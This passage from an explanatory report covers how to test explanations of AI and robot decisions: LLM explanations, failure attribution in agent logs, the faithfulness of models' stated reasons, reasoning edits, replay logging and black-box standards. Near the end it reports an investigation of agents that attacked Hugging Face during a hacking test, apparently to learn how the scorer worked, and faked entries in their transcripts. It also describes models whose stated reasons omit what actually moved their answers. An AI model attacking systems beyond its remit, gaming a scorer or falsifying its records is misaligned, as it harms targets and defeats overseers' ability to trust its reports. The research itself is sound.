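Love and colleagues ran such a test on the memory exercise to compare language models with their own search. They tested phi4, which has 14 billion weights, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion. Both models received everything the search uses: the behaviour tree, a description of the state variables and how they influence one another, and the complete episodic memory. They also received examples of correct explanations from other runs. One prompt was for a single reason, and another was for several, each with the change that would have brought about the foil.

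| Model | Reasons requested | Planted cause found | Answers citing a variable that does not exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | one | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4 | several | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | several | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

The search found the planted cause every time, in about half a second. Some of the variables the models invented had names close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the tree or the state. Even when a model named a correct variable, it often gave a value that didn't match the memory. Love and colleagues think the models had trouble finding the right value in such a long record.

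The comparison is a little unfair to the single-reason prompt. The search returned almost ten explanations on average and passed if the planted cause was among them. A model that gave only one reason could name a genuine cause and still fail. When the researchers compared the reasons with the search's whole list, 59 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's single reasons included a correct variable.

Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and each had to do everything in one long prompt, so we can't infer much about the best current models from these percentages. Love and colleagues accept that a chain of prompts with narrower tasks might do better, although they expect invented content to remain a problem. The checks work for any model. Someone with the tree and the memory can look up whether a named variable exists and had the stated value, then change it in the causal model and see whether the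 foil occurs.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers have tested larger models on the logs of software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Several agents often work together, so when the result is wrong, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a judge, a language model that reads the log, identifies exactly that step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the judge only has to identify the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

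Calling a step decisive implies that the run would have succeeded if that step had been correct. The judge does not rerun anything to test this.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs labelled by human experts. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 runs, 126 from automatically generated groups of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Models that read the whole log at once were better at naming the agent responsible for the failure, while models that read it step by step were better at finding the step. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for three models reading step by step. They named the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. Allowing an error of up to three steps raised the figure for steps to about 60 per cent.

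The experts' labels are also opinions about what would have happened. A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, replaces them with an experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each paired with a successful run. These failures are much better evidence than opinions, although an agent that makes random choices could fail after the injection for an unrelated reason. Rerunning the steps after that point, with and without the error, would show how often that happens.

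*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three general-purpose models, without special training, on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. Each run has 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

Xu and Gao then trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the faulty step in all 311 text-game runs, and in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs from another agent system. In one of the game runs, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book was not there. Recognising this mistake should require comparing the two steps, which the classifier cannot do, so it evidently recognised the wording of injected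 errors. In 310 of the 311 game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error, which was an even easier clue.

Judges trained on the benchmark's labels learned to rely on this clue, and two small models reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy after training. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the error, without moving the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost only 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, so their scores, though lower, are better evidence of real debugging. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because existing methods already attribute errors in them almost perfectly. Xu and Gao's audit gives a reason to check for such clues when scores on injected errors are near perfect.

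Developers mostly need to explain errors that nobody injected. A benchmark called AFTraj contains both kinds, and its judges have to raise an alarm as the run unfolds:

| Method | 108 injected errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

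GPT-4.1 and the word classifier have the same overall score, but the classifier is nearly useless on natural failures. The type of task may explain part of this difference, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. Both language models still missed nearly half of the natural failures.

Some scores can also make a useless method look good. In a benchmark called Aegis, the judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7.

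Even a perfect judge could not always name a single decisive step, because a log may contain several errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection called TRAIL, in which human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs, an average of nearly six per log. If either of two errors was enough to make a run fail, correcting only one would not have prevented the failure, just as removing one of the two obstacles on the simulated track would have left the other to cause the same result.

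A developer can use the judge's answer to decide where to look first, then restore the run to the named step, correct that step and let the agents continue from there several times. If most of these runs succeed, they support the judge's answer regardless of how the judge reached it.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what moves its answer?

People may expect a language model to explain its own decisions accurately. An experimenter can test an explanation by changing one thing in the question and asking again.

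In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and described each candidate's strengths. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If the stated reasons had been the real ones, the model would still have preferred the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70 per cent of the time. None of its explanations for either question mentioned gender.

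To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept was different or missing. They then calculated two numbers for every concept. The causal effect is how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes:

CE = average over alternative values c′ of KL( P(answer | question with c′) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

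KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The other number is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they tend to cite those with the smallest.

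The researchers used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each question. The ranges are 90 per cent credible intervals.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

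The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question describes a young woman who collapsed during cheerleading practice and asks for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

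Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, explaining that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had been asking for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the refusal. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible. GPT-4o's explanation gave a sensible reason for not answering but left out the influence of wealth.

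### Do the reasons help to predict other decisions?

An explanation can leave out an influence and still tell people something useful about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this usefulness. They ask a model to decide a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain its decision. They then take a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. A separate predictor model guesses what the first model will decide there, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

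NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases, and averaged the results of five predictors. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11 to 37 per cent.

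This evidence may not show that the explanations are true of the process behind the decision. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that such evidence often supports a weaker claim. Wang discusses language models that explain human decisions, but the argument also applies to models that explain their own. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a convincing rationale for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two by guessing the choice and then adding plausible reasons. An account should be credited as an explanation only if it passes a test that reasons added this way would fail.

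For comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The second model had the case and the decision, but no access to the process by which the first model reached it.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
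| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation did better than the outside model's in all five families, by margins too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the outside model achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so any capable model that sees the case and the answer can provide most of what makes these explanations useful. Only the remainder is evidence of self-knowledge.

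Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which the stated principle would have ruled out.

The models' randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. For one Qwen 3 model, a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of 77.8 per cent, while the explanations gave a gain of 35.6 per cent.

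The gains also varied widely by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not be good enough where safety is critical. An explanation that helps an investigator predict what a model will do in similar cases can still be wrong about the case under investigation.

### Asking a model what would change its own answer

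A more direct approach is to ask the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own decision and then test that explanation. The model edits the input in a way it predicts will change its answer. The experimenter then gives the model the edited input and checks whether the answer changes.

The edit often fails. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model solved a maths problem and then had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and when the researchers gave the problem back to the model, it answered 26. They also found that the result of this last step depends heavily on whether the model can still see the earlier conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which calls these explanations unreliable, recommends testing the edited input in a new conversation so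 that the model can't see its previous answer.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with between one billion and more than 70 billion weights. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and how pairs of sentences were logically related. Larger models were much better at writing counterfactuals that changed their own answers. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The models came from two older families of freely available models, and every task had only two possible answers, so the trend may not continue for newer models or harder decisions.

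One version of the prompt told the model to identify the key reasons for its answer first and then edit those parts. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. It also made them less faithful, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model may answer differently when it sees the same question again, or when someone merely removes a comma. Even when the model's proposed edit changes the answer, an experimenter should also repeat the original question several times and try edits that leave its meaning unchanged. If the answer changes just as often in these controls, the proposed edit does not explain it.

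A language model that reads a robot's log can propose counterfactuals, and the robot's own controller can test them. Suppose the model proposes that the delivery robot would have driven on if its speed had been 0.8 m/s. Running the robot's rule with that speed and the recorded reading confirms this. The statement is then true of the controller, and not just a post-hoc narrative, however the model produced it.

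### When written reasoning is part of the cause

Many language models write out reasoning before they give an answer. This text differs from an explanation that a model composes afterwards, because the model reads it while producing its decision. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe the process as repeated calls to one function M:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's input, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Only the resulting sequence carries information from one call to the next. The reasoning is therefore part of the recorded state that caused the decision. A sentence the model writes after the decision can influence only what comes later.

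Levy and colleagues compare a language model's written reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. The words on the board let you continue, but they need not include every calculation, and you could write them in a private code. They also describe a program that calculates the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using the earlier numbers to find the next. A second program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It finds the same answer, but a reader who took its written numbers literally would misunderstand them.

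One can find out whether the reasoning mattered by editing it and running the model again:

1. Restore the recorded input and the reasoning up to the sentence in question.
2. Replace that sentence.
3. Delete everything the model wrote after it, and let the model continue with the same random draws.
4. Compare the new decision with the recorded one.

The third step is necessary because the later sentences depend on the earlier one. If the investigator changes "a pedestrian is close" but leaves "so I should stop" in place, the model will probably still stop.

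A robot's model usually sees a camera image as well as its own text, and then editing the text alone can be misleading. Suppose three delivery robots each write one sentence about the road before they decide. An investigator runs each robot's model with every combination of image and sentence:

| Image shows | Sentence | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | "A pedestrian is close." | stop | stop | stop |
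| pedestrian | "The way is clear." | drive on | stop | stop |
| empty road | "A pedestrian is close." | stop | drive on | stop |
| empty road | "The way is clear." | drive on | drive on | drive on |

Robot A decides by the sentence and robot B by the image, so robot B's sentence is accurate but doesn't affect its decision. Robot C stops if either the sentence or the image indicates a pedestrian. When both do, removing the pedestrian from the sentence alone would not change the decision, which would suggest that the text is irrelevant. Yet a sentence that mentions a pedestrian is enough to stop the robot on an empty road.

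If the decision changes, the tokens mattered, but not necessarily because of what they mean in English. To test this, the investigator can also reword the sentence without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the decision as often as changing the meaning does, the sentence's English meaning is a poor explanation of the decision. Xu and Gao used this control on their failure-attribution judges by having another model reword the faulty step. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 1.4 percentage points, within the range of chance, so the judge's accuracy did not depend on the exact words.

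Reasoning that passes both tests can still be incomplete. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models left out factors that had affected their answers or ignored details in their own text. Other researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly. Investigators therefore have to test the particular model in use on decisions like the one they are investigating.

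The test also has to use the reasoning from the original run. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking a model to explain itself can change its decisions. If a robot's model chose to stop without writing anything, and an investigator reruns it with the added instruction "give your reasons first", a different process produces the new text. The text may contain good reasons for stopping, but they were not part of the recorded state.

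### Putting a computed answer into words

A language model can also help without finding the reasons itself. Love and colleagues suggest using one to turn a person's question into a fact and a foil, and the result of the search into ordinary sentences. The causal claim then comes from the search, and the model's wording needs to be checked against it. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can distort a faithful explanation by reading too much into it, leaving something out or inventing a causal claim.

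Take the delivery robot again. The search finds that it would have driven on at 0.8 m/s instead of 1.2, with the measured distance held at 5.2 m. All of these rewordings sound like that answer, and all of them are wrong:

| Rewording | Mistake |
|---|---|
| "It would have driven on if it had been going slower." | At 1.0 m/s it would still have stopped. |
| "It stopped because it was going too fast to be safe." | The search did not consider what speed is safe. |
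| "Robots moving at 0.8 m/s don't stop for pedestrians." | They stop for anyone measured at less than 5.2 m away. |
| "Its speed was the only reason it stopped." | With an error-free sensor, it would have driven on at the same speed. |
| "At 0.8 m/s it would have passed the pedestrian safely." | This is about the outcome, and the search covered only the decision. |

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restrictive prompts, a fixed structure for the output and a separate verification step. For a counterfactual explanation, the structure could have fields for the fact, the foil, the changed variable with its old and new values, whatever stayed the same, and the episode concerned. Ordinary code can then compare the names and numbers in the finished text with those fields. Claims that the model adds in words, such as "too fast to be safe", are harder to detect. A second language model could look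 for them, but it might miss them because they are as plausible under that model as under the first. A fixed sentence template, like the one Gyevnar and colleagues used for their driverless car, avoids the problem but makes the prose stiffer.

There should also be a field for uncertainty. If the chance that door B would have been open lies between 0.43 and 0.86, it is wrong to say "it would probably have been open", because the chance could be below one half. The text should give both limits and any assumption that narrowed the range.

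The same question can also imply different foils. "Why did you stop there?" may mean "why didn't you drive on?" or "why didn't you stop further back?" If the language model picks the wrong foil, the search will return a correct answer to a question the person didn't ask. The system can guard against this by including the foil in its reply, as in "I stopped instead of driving on because...", so that the person can correct it.

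The language model should not decide on its own which explanations to leave out. Love and colleagues' search sometimes returned 37 explanations, and they suggest that a model could shorten such a list. But the model could keep three true explanations about the user's behaviour and omit a fourth about a fault in the robot. If the selection follows a stated rule, such as one based on effect sizes from repeated simulation, an engineer can check why an explanation is missing. The full list should remain available to anyone who asks for it.

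## What must be recorded to answer the question later?

Running the delivery robot's rule again at 0.8 m/s takes a fraction of a second and shows whether the robot would have driven on. But an investigator can do this only if the company still has the 5.2 m reading and the rule as it stood that afternoon. If the log contains only "stopped for pedestrian, 14:32", nobody can check an answer, whether it came from a search or a language model.

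### What a replay needs

Replaying a decision requires a record of everything that could have affected it. Questions about outcomes also require a record of what the robot did next and how the episode ended.

| What to record | A question that nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, as the policy received them | Would it have driven on if it had measured 6 m? |
| Internal memory and beliefs | Would it have stopped if it had not seen a child there two seconds earlier? |
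| Software and model versions | Would last month's version have made the same decision? |
| Settings | Would a smaller safety margin have changed the decision? |
| The policy's random draws | Would it still have swerved if the obstacle had been further away? |
| Timing | Would it have braked if the warning had arrived a tenth of a second sooner? |
| Commands issued | Would it have stopped in time if the motors had obeyed the program? |
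| Commands executed | Would a different command have helped, or did the brakes fail? |
| Outcomes | Would the van still have hit the car if the car had braked more gently? |

The first row specifies inputs "as the policy received them" because most programs process sensor data before using it. Suppose the 5.2 m was the average of the last three readings, 6.2, 5.2 and 4.2 m, and the log kept only the latest. An investigator who puts 4.2 m into the rule will correctly find that the robot stops, but will wrongly conclude that it would have driven on only at about 0.13 m/s or slower, instead of 0.8 m/s or slower.

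The log should include the raw data too. To find out whether the robot would have stopped with a clean lens, someone has to alter the original image and run the image-processing software on it again. They can't do that if the log contains only the processed distance.

Internal memory is easy to overlook because it doesn't come from a sensor. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a well-designed robot will remember that someone is there. In a replay that starts with an empty memory, the robot will detect only the van and drive on. The episodic memory that Love and colleagues use for behaviour trees avoids this problem by storing every change to the state variables.

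If the random draws were not recorded, one can still calculate how likely the policy was to decide otherwise, as in the earlier example of the swerving robot. The robot's own record is not enough to calculate how likely chance events in the outside world were to turn out differently.

### Replaying with nothing changed

Before relying on a modified replay, an investigator should run an unmodified one and compare it with the record. If the decisions differ, something is missing from the record or the replay is running a different program.

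Suppose that, after the incident, an engineer changed the delivery robot's threshold from 4 + 1.5 × speed to 4 + 1.0 × speed, and nobody recorded the old setting. At 1.2 m/s, the new threshold is 5.2 m. The recorded reading of 5.2 m is not below it, so the robot drives on in a replay with unchanged inputs, although the real robot stopped. An investigator who skipped this check and only ran the replay at 0.8 m/s would also see the robot drive on, and would wrongly attribute this to the lower speed.

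Passing the check is necessary but doesn't prove that the record is complete. The log with only the latest reading passed because the latest reading (4.2 m) and the average (5.2 m) both make the robot stop. The check is stricter if it also compares intermediate values, such as the distance the rule used, and replays neighbouring decisions, especially those that went the other way. If the reading before those three was 7.2 m, the average one step earlier was 6.2 m and the robot drove on. A replay of that step from the incomplete log would use only the latest reading, 5.2 m, and produce a decision to stop.

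### Why a complete record may not repeat

Even when everything in the table has been recorded, an unchanged replay can give a different result. One reason is that graphics processors, which run most neural networks, add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Computers round after each step, so the order affects the total. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Such differences are tiny, but they can change the decision when two actions score almost the same.

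Message timing is another reason. A robot's camera, planner and motors often run as separate programs that send each other messages. If a camera image arrives a millisecond after the planner starts calculating, the planner uses the previous image. If the computer is busier during the replay, that order can reverse. The record therefore needs each message's arrival time as well as the time the sensor produced it, and the replay has to deliver the messages in the recorded order.

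A robot may query a remote service, such as a language model or a map server, that the provider may have updated since. Storing the service's replies and feeding them back is enough for the unchanged replay. But if the change leads the robot to send a new query, the record contains no reply to it. Only the old version of the service can supply one, so somebody has to keep that version.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) applied the check in *D'BEAST*. They reran ten simulated drives up to a chosen moment to test a different decision there, and excluded one run that departed from the recording before that moment. Where exact repetition is impossible, an investigator can run both the unchanged and the changed replay many times. If the robot stops in 97 of 100 unchanged runs and in 12 of 100 changed ones, the change clearly matters, though the answer about the recorded episode is only probable.

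The old system may also no longer be available. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of those agents' actions and written reasoning. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which the command shown was not the one that ran. The investigators left most of the reading to other AI agents, which they found often unreliable, and inspected only a small number of passages themselves. They concluded that the attacking agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, but they could not test this by rerunning the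 model behind about 95 per cent of those agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Following a change through an event log

A replay normally reruns the program. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rovai, 2026) instead uses a log of events. Each entry has a time step, called a tick, and adds or removes one fact, such as "robot 7 is at the depot". Applying the entries up to a given tick, in order, to the initial facts gives the complete state at that tick.

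To answer a counterfactual question, the method copies the log up to a chosen tick and inserts a change there. The permitted changes are adding or removing a fact, moving something to another location, and altering what somebody knows. Rules or a simulator then produce the later entries. Suppose a dispatcher told robot 7 at tick 3 that the ramp was closed, so the robot took the street and met a pedestrian. An investigator can delete the robot's knowledge of the closure at tick 3 and let the rules generate a new continuation, in which the robot takes the ramp.

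For some questions, the method doesn't generate a continuation at all. It traces which earlier events an event could have depended on. Two events are linked if they involve the same object, and the method follows these links backwards in time. Here is an invented log of colliding balls:

| Tick | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Yellow hits green |
| 10 | Red hits blue |
| 15 | Purple hits yellow |
| 20 | Blue hits green |

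Blue and green collide at tick 20. Earlier events at ticks 5 and 10 each involved one of these balls, and yellow and red also took part in them. These two events are the causal ancestors of the collision at tick 20. Purple also hit yellow, but only after yellow had hit green, so it could not have affected that collision. Under Rovai's rule, an event would not have happened without an object if and only if the object appears in the event or in one of its ancestors. Removing red therefore removes the collision at tick 10 and its descendant at tick 20, while removing purple leaves the collision at tick 20 unchanged.

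The rule relies on three conditions:

- **Closed events.** Every event that depends on the state of any of the objects is in the log.
- **Independence.** An event does not depend on objects outside its recorded history.
- **No new interactions.** Removing an object does not lead to events that the log lacks.

These conditions are hard to meet even for balls on a table. If red had been blocking another ball from hitting green, removing red would cause a collision that is not in the log. For such cases, Rovai adds a rule of thumb that predicts a new collision between two objects if both had hit the removed one.

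All three conditions can also hold when the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose blue was already rolling towards green, and red only nudged it from behind. Without red, blue would still have hit green, slightly later, yet the rule implies that the collision would not have happened. The rule also needs each later event in the chain to be one that would not have occurred without the earlier event. Sharing an object doesn't guarantee that, for the same reason that removing one of two obstacles did not prevent the simulated car's crash.

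Rovai tested the method on 75,618 questions from CLEVRER, a benchmark of short computer-generated videos of colliding objects. The table compares the method's accuracy with published results for NS-DR, an earlier system that combines a neural network with explicit rules, and ALOE, a neural network trained on the task.

| Question | Event log | NS-DR | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | 98.0% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
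| What caused this event? | 99.9% | 79.6% | 96.0% |
| What will happen next? | 69.5% | 68.7% | 87.5% |
| What would have happened without this object? | 59.9% | 42.2% | 75.6% |

The event-log method was nearly perfect on questions about what had happened but well behind ALOE on counterfactual ones. Tracing ancestors alone answered only 48.0 per cent of the counterfactual questions correctly, and the rule of thumb for new collisions added the rest of the method's score. The method also had the advantage of reading positions and collisions from the benchmark's own list instead of extracting them from the video. A robot's log comes from its sensors and can leave out a pedestrian they failed to detect.

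Rovai also tried a general-purpose physics simulator on the counterfactual questions, and it scored 19.6 per cent. Running the simulator first with every object in place would have shown whether it could reproduce the recorded collisions.

On a second benchmark, about simulated villagers who meet and share news, the event log scored 100 per cent and a small language model scored 81.2 per cent. Rovai built this benchmark and used the event log's replay as the answer key, so the log's perfect score was guaranteed. The result shows that the language model often failed to follow the rules consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rules describe any real group of people.

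### Replaying the training instead of the scene

The record of an episode can show that a driving policy would have gone straight on if the car had been further from the kerb, but not why the policy had learned to turn when it was that close to the kerb. Irfan and colleagues explain why the policy learned this by replaying the log of its training.

Their policy is a table with a value for every combination of situation and action, and the car always takes the action with the highest value. Training changes one value at a time with a standard method called Q-learning:

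Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ(1 − d) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The car took action a in situation s, received reward r and ended up in situation s′. The update moves the old value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size α determines how far it moves, and d is 1 if the episode ended there, in which case the update leaves out the value of the next action. The log stores all these quantities for each update except the discount factor γ, which is fixed, so anyone with the starting table can repeat the training exactly. When Irfan and colleagues replayed the training without changes, they reproduced the trained table and every recorded decision.

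The car drove in CARLA and chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. Training progressed from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The researchers call an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to give way. They compared three policies:

- **Full** keeps every update.
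- **Skip** omits the bad experiences.
- **Neutralize** keeps the bad experiences but removes their penalties.

Each policy then drove from the same 40 starting positions, none of which had appeared in training:

| Training stage | Goals reached, Full | Goals reached, Skip | Goals reached, Neutralize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
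| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three of the six stages, the bad experiences made almost no difference. In the loop and pedestrian stages, keeping them without their penalties was much worse than leaving them out. An update in which the car left the road still includes a reward for the progress it made on the way, so without the penalty the mistake can look like a good choice.

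The researchers also looked for the experiences behind single decisions. They took cases in which Skip or Neutralize failed and found a decision shortly before the failure where the full policy would have acted differently. The full policy's action is the fact and the failing policy's action is the foil. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the full policy's choice if they removed the experiences or just their penalties. They tried only groups from that situation and the situations it leads to, so a smaller group could exist elsewhere in the log.

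The search found a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 of them the policy switched to the foil. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. In one case, the policy steered left and braked rather than going straight and accelerating. In training episode 435, going straight and accelerating in the same situation had taken the car off the road. With that experience, turning left scored 6.14 points higher than going straight, but without it, going straight scored 1.49 points higher. With the experience but not its penalty, turning left still scored higher, but only by 0.48.

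Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. This is a weak control because each update changes one table entry, and most entries have nothing to do with the decision. Removing ordinary experiences of the foil in the same situation was a fairer comparison. It changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so some decisions also depended on ordinary experiences.

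To test whether these decisions affected the driving, the researchers let a failing policy drive up to the chosen moment and then handed control to the full policy. The policy without the identified experiences failed in all nine runs that repeated correctly. With the handover, the full policy reached the goal in three of them. In the other six, the handover came too late for the full policy to recover.

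These answers are exact for the log, but they don't show what the car would have learned if the experience had never happened. After a different experience in episode 435, the car would have explored other actions and collected different data from then on. The training log doesn't contain that data, just as a recording of traffic doesn't contain other road users' reactions to a change.

Several details also weaken the result for the full task. The bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the policy's updates, and the researchers didn't test whether removing as many ordinary updates would do similar damage. Many of the policy's choices were close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small edits could easily reverse them. The full policy passed through the situation in question in only 38 of the 140 cases from which the 47 decisions came, so many of the explanations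 describe what it would have done in situations it did not reach.

Exact replay of training is possible here because the policy is a table. In a neural network, each update changes weights that affect many situations at once, and Irfan and colleagues expect that one would have to estimate an experience's influence. For either kind of policy, the manufacturer must keep the training log as well as the episode log.

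### What standards and laws require

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and researchers have proposed an equivalent for robots, called the ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of the robot's internal states just before an accident would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. The paper does not specify what to record or how often.

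*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) fills in many of these details in a draft standard. The draft has separate fields for each motor's commanded position and the position it reached, so an investigator can tell a wrong command from a failed brake. Other fields hold sensor values, camera images, sound, typed or spoken commands, and a code for each decision with a reason in words. Data flow only from the robot to the black box, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

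Nearly all of these fields are optional. The suggested interval is two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and ten seconds for camera images. At 1.2 m/s, the delivery robot covers 2.4 m in two seconds. If the last log entry before the stop was almost two seconds old, it could show a stationary pedestrian at 7.6 m when the robot's rule received 5.2 m. In an unchanged replay from that entry, the robot would then drive on instead of stopping.

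The reason field also needs care. In the draft's example, a robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". This is faithful if the code that makes the decision also writes the reason. If a separate module writes it, it is a post-hoc explanation and may not reflect why the robot turned.

The storage is also limited, and new entries overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's crash recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Questions about earlier events need another record. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers investigating a mock accident with a wearable robot combined the black box's data with interviews of the wearer and witnesses. A separate standard, IEEE 7001, defines levels of transparency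 for different groups, including accident investigators.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads while a driver stays ready to take over. It requires a data storage system that records specified events, including switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious faults. Each entry must include the reason for the event, where the regulation lists one that applies, the date and time, and a way to identify the software version.

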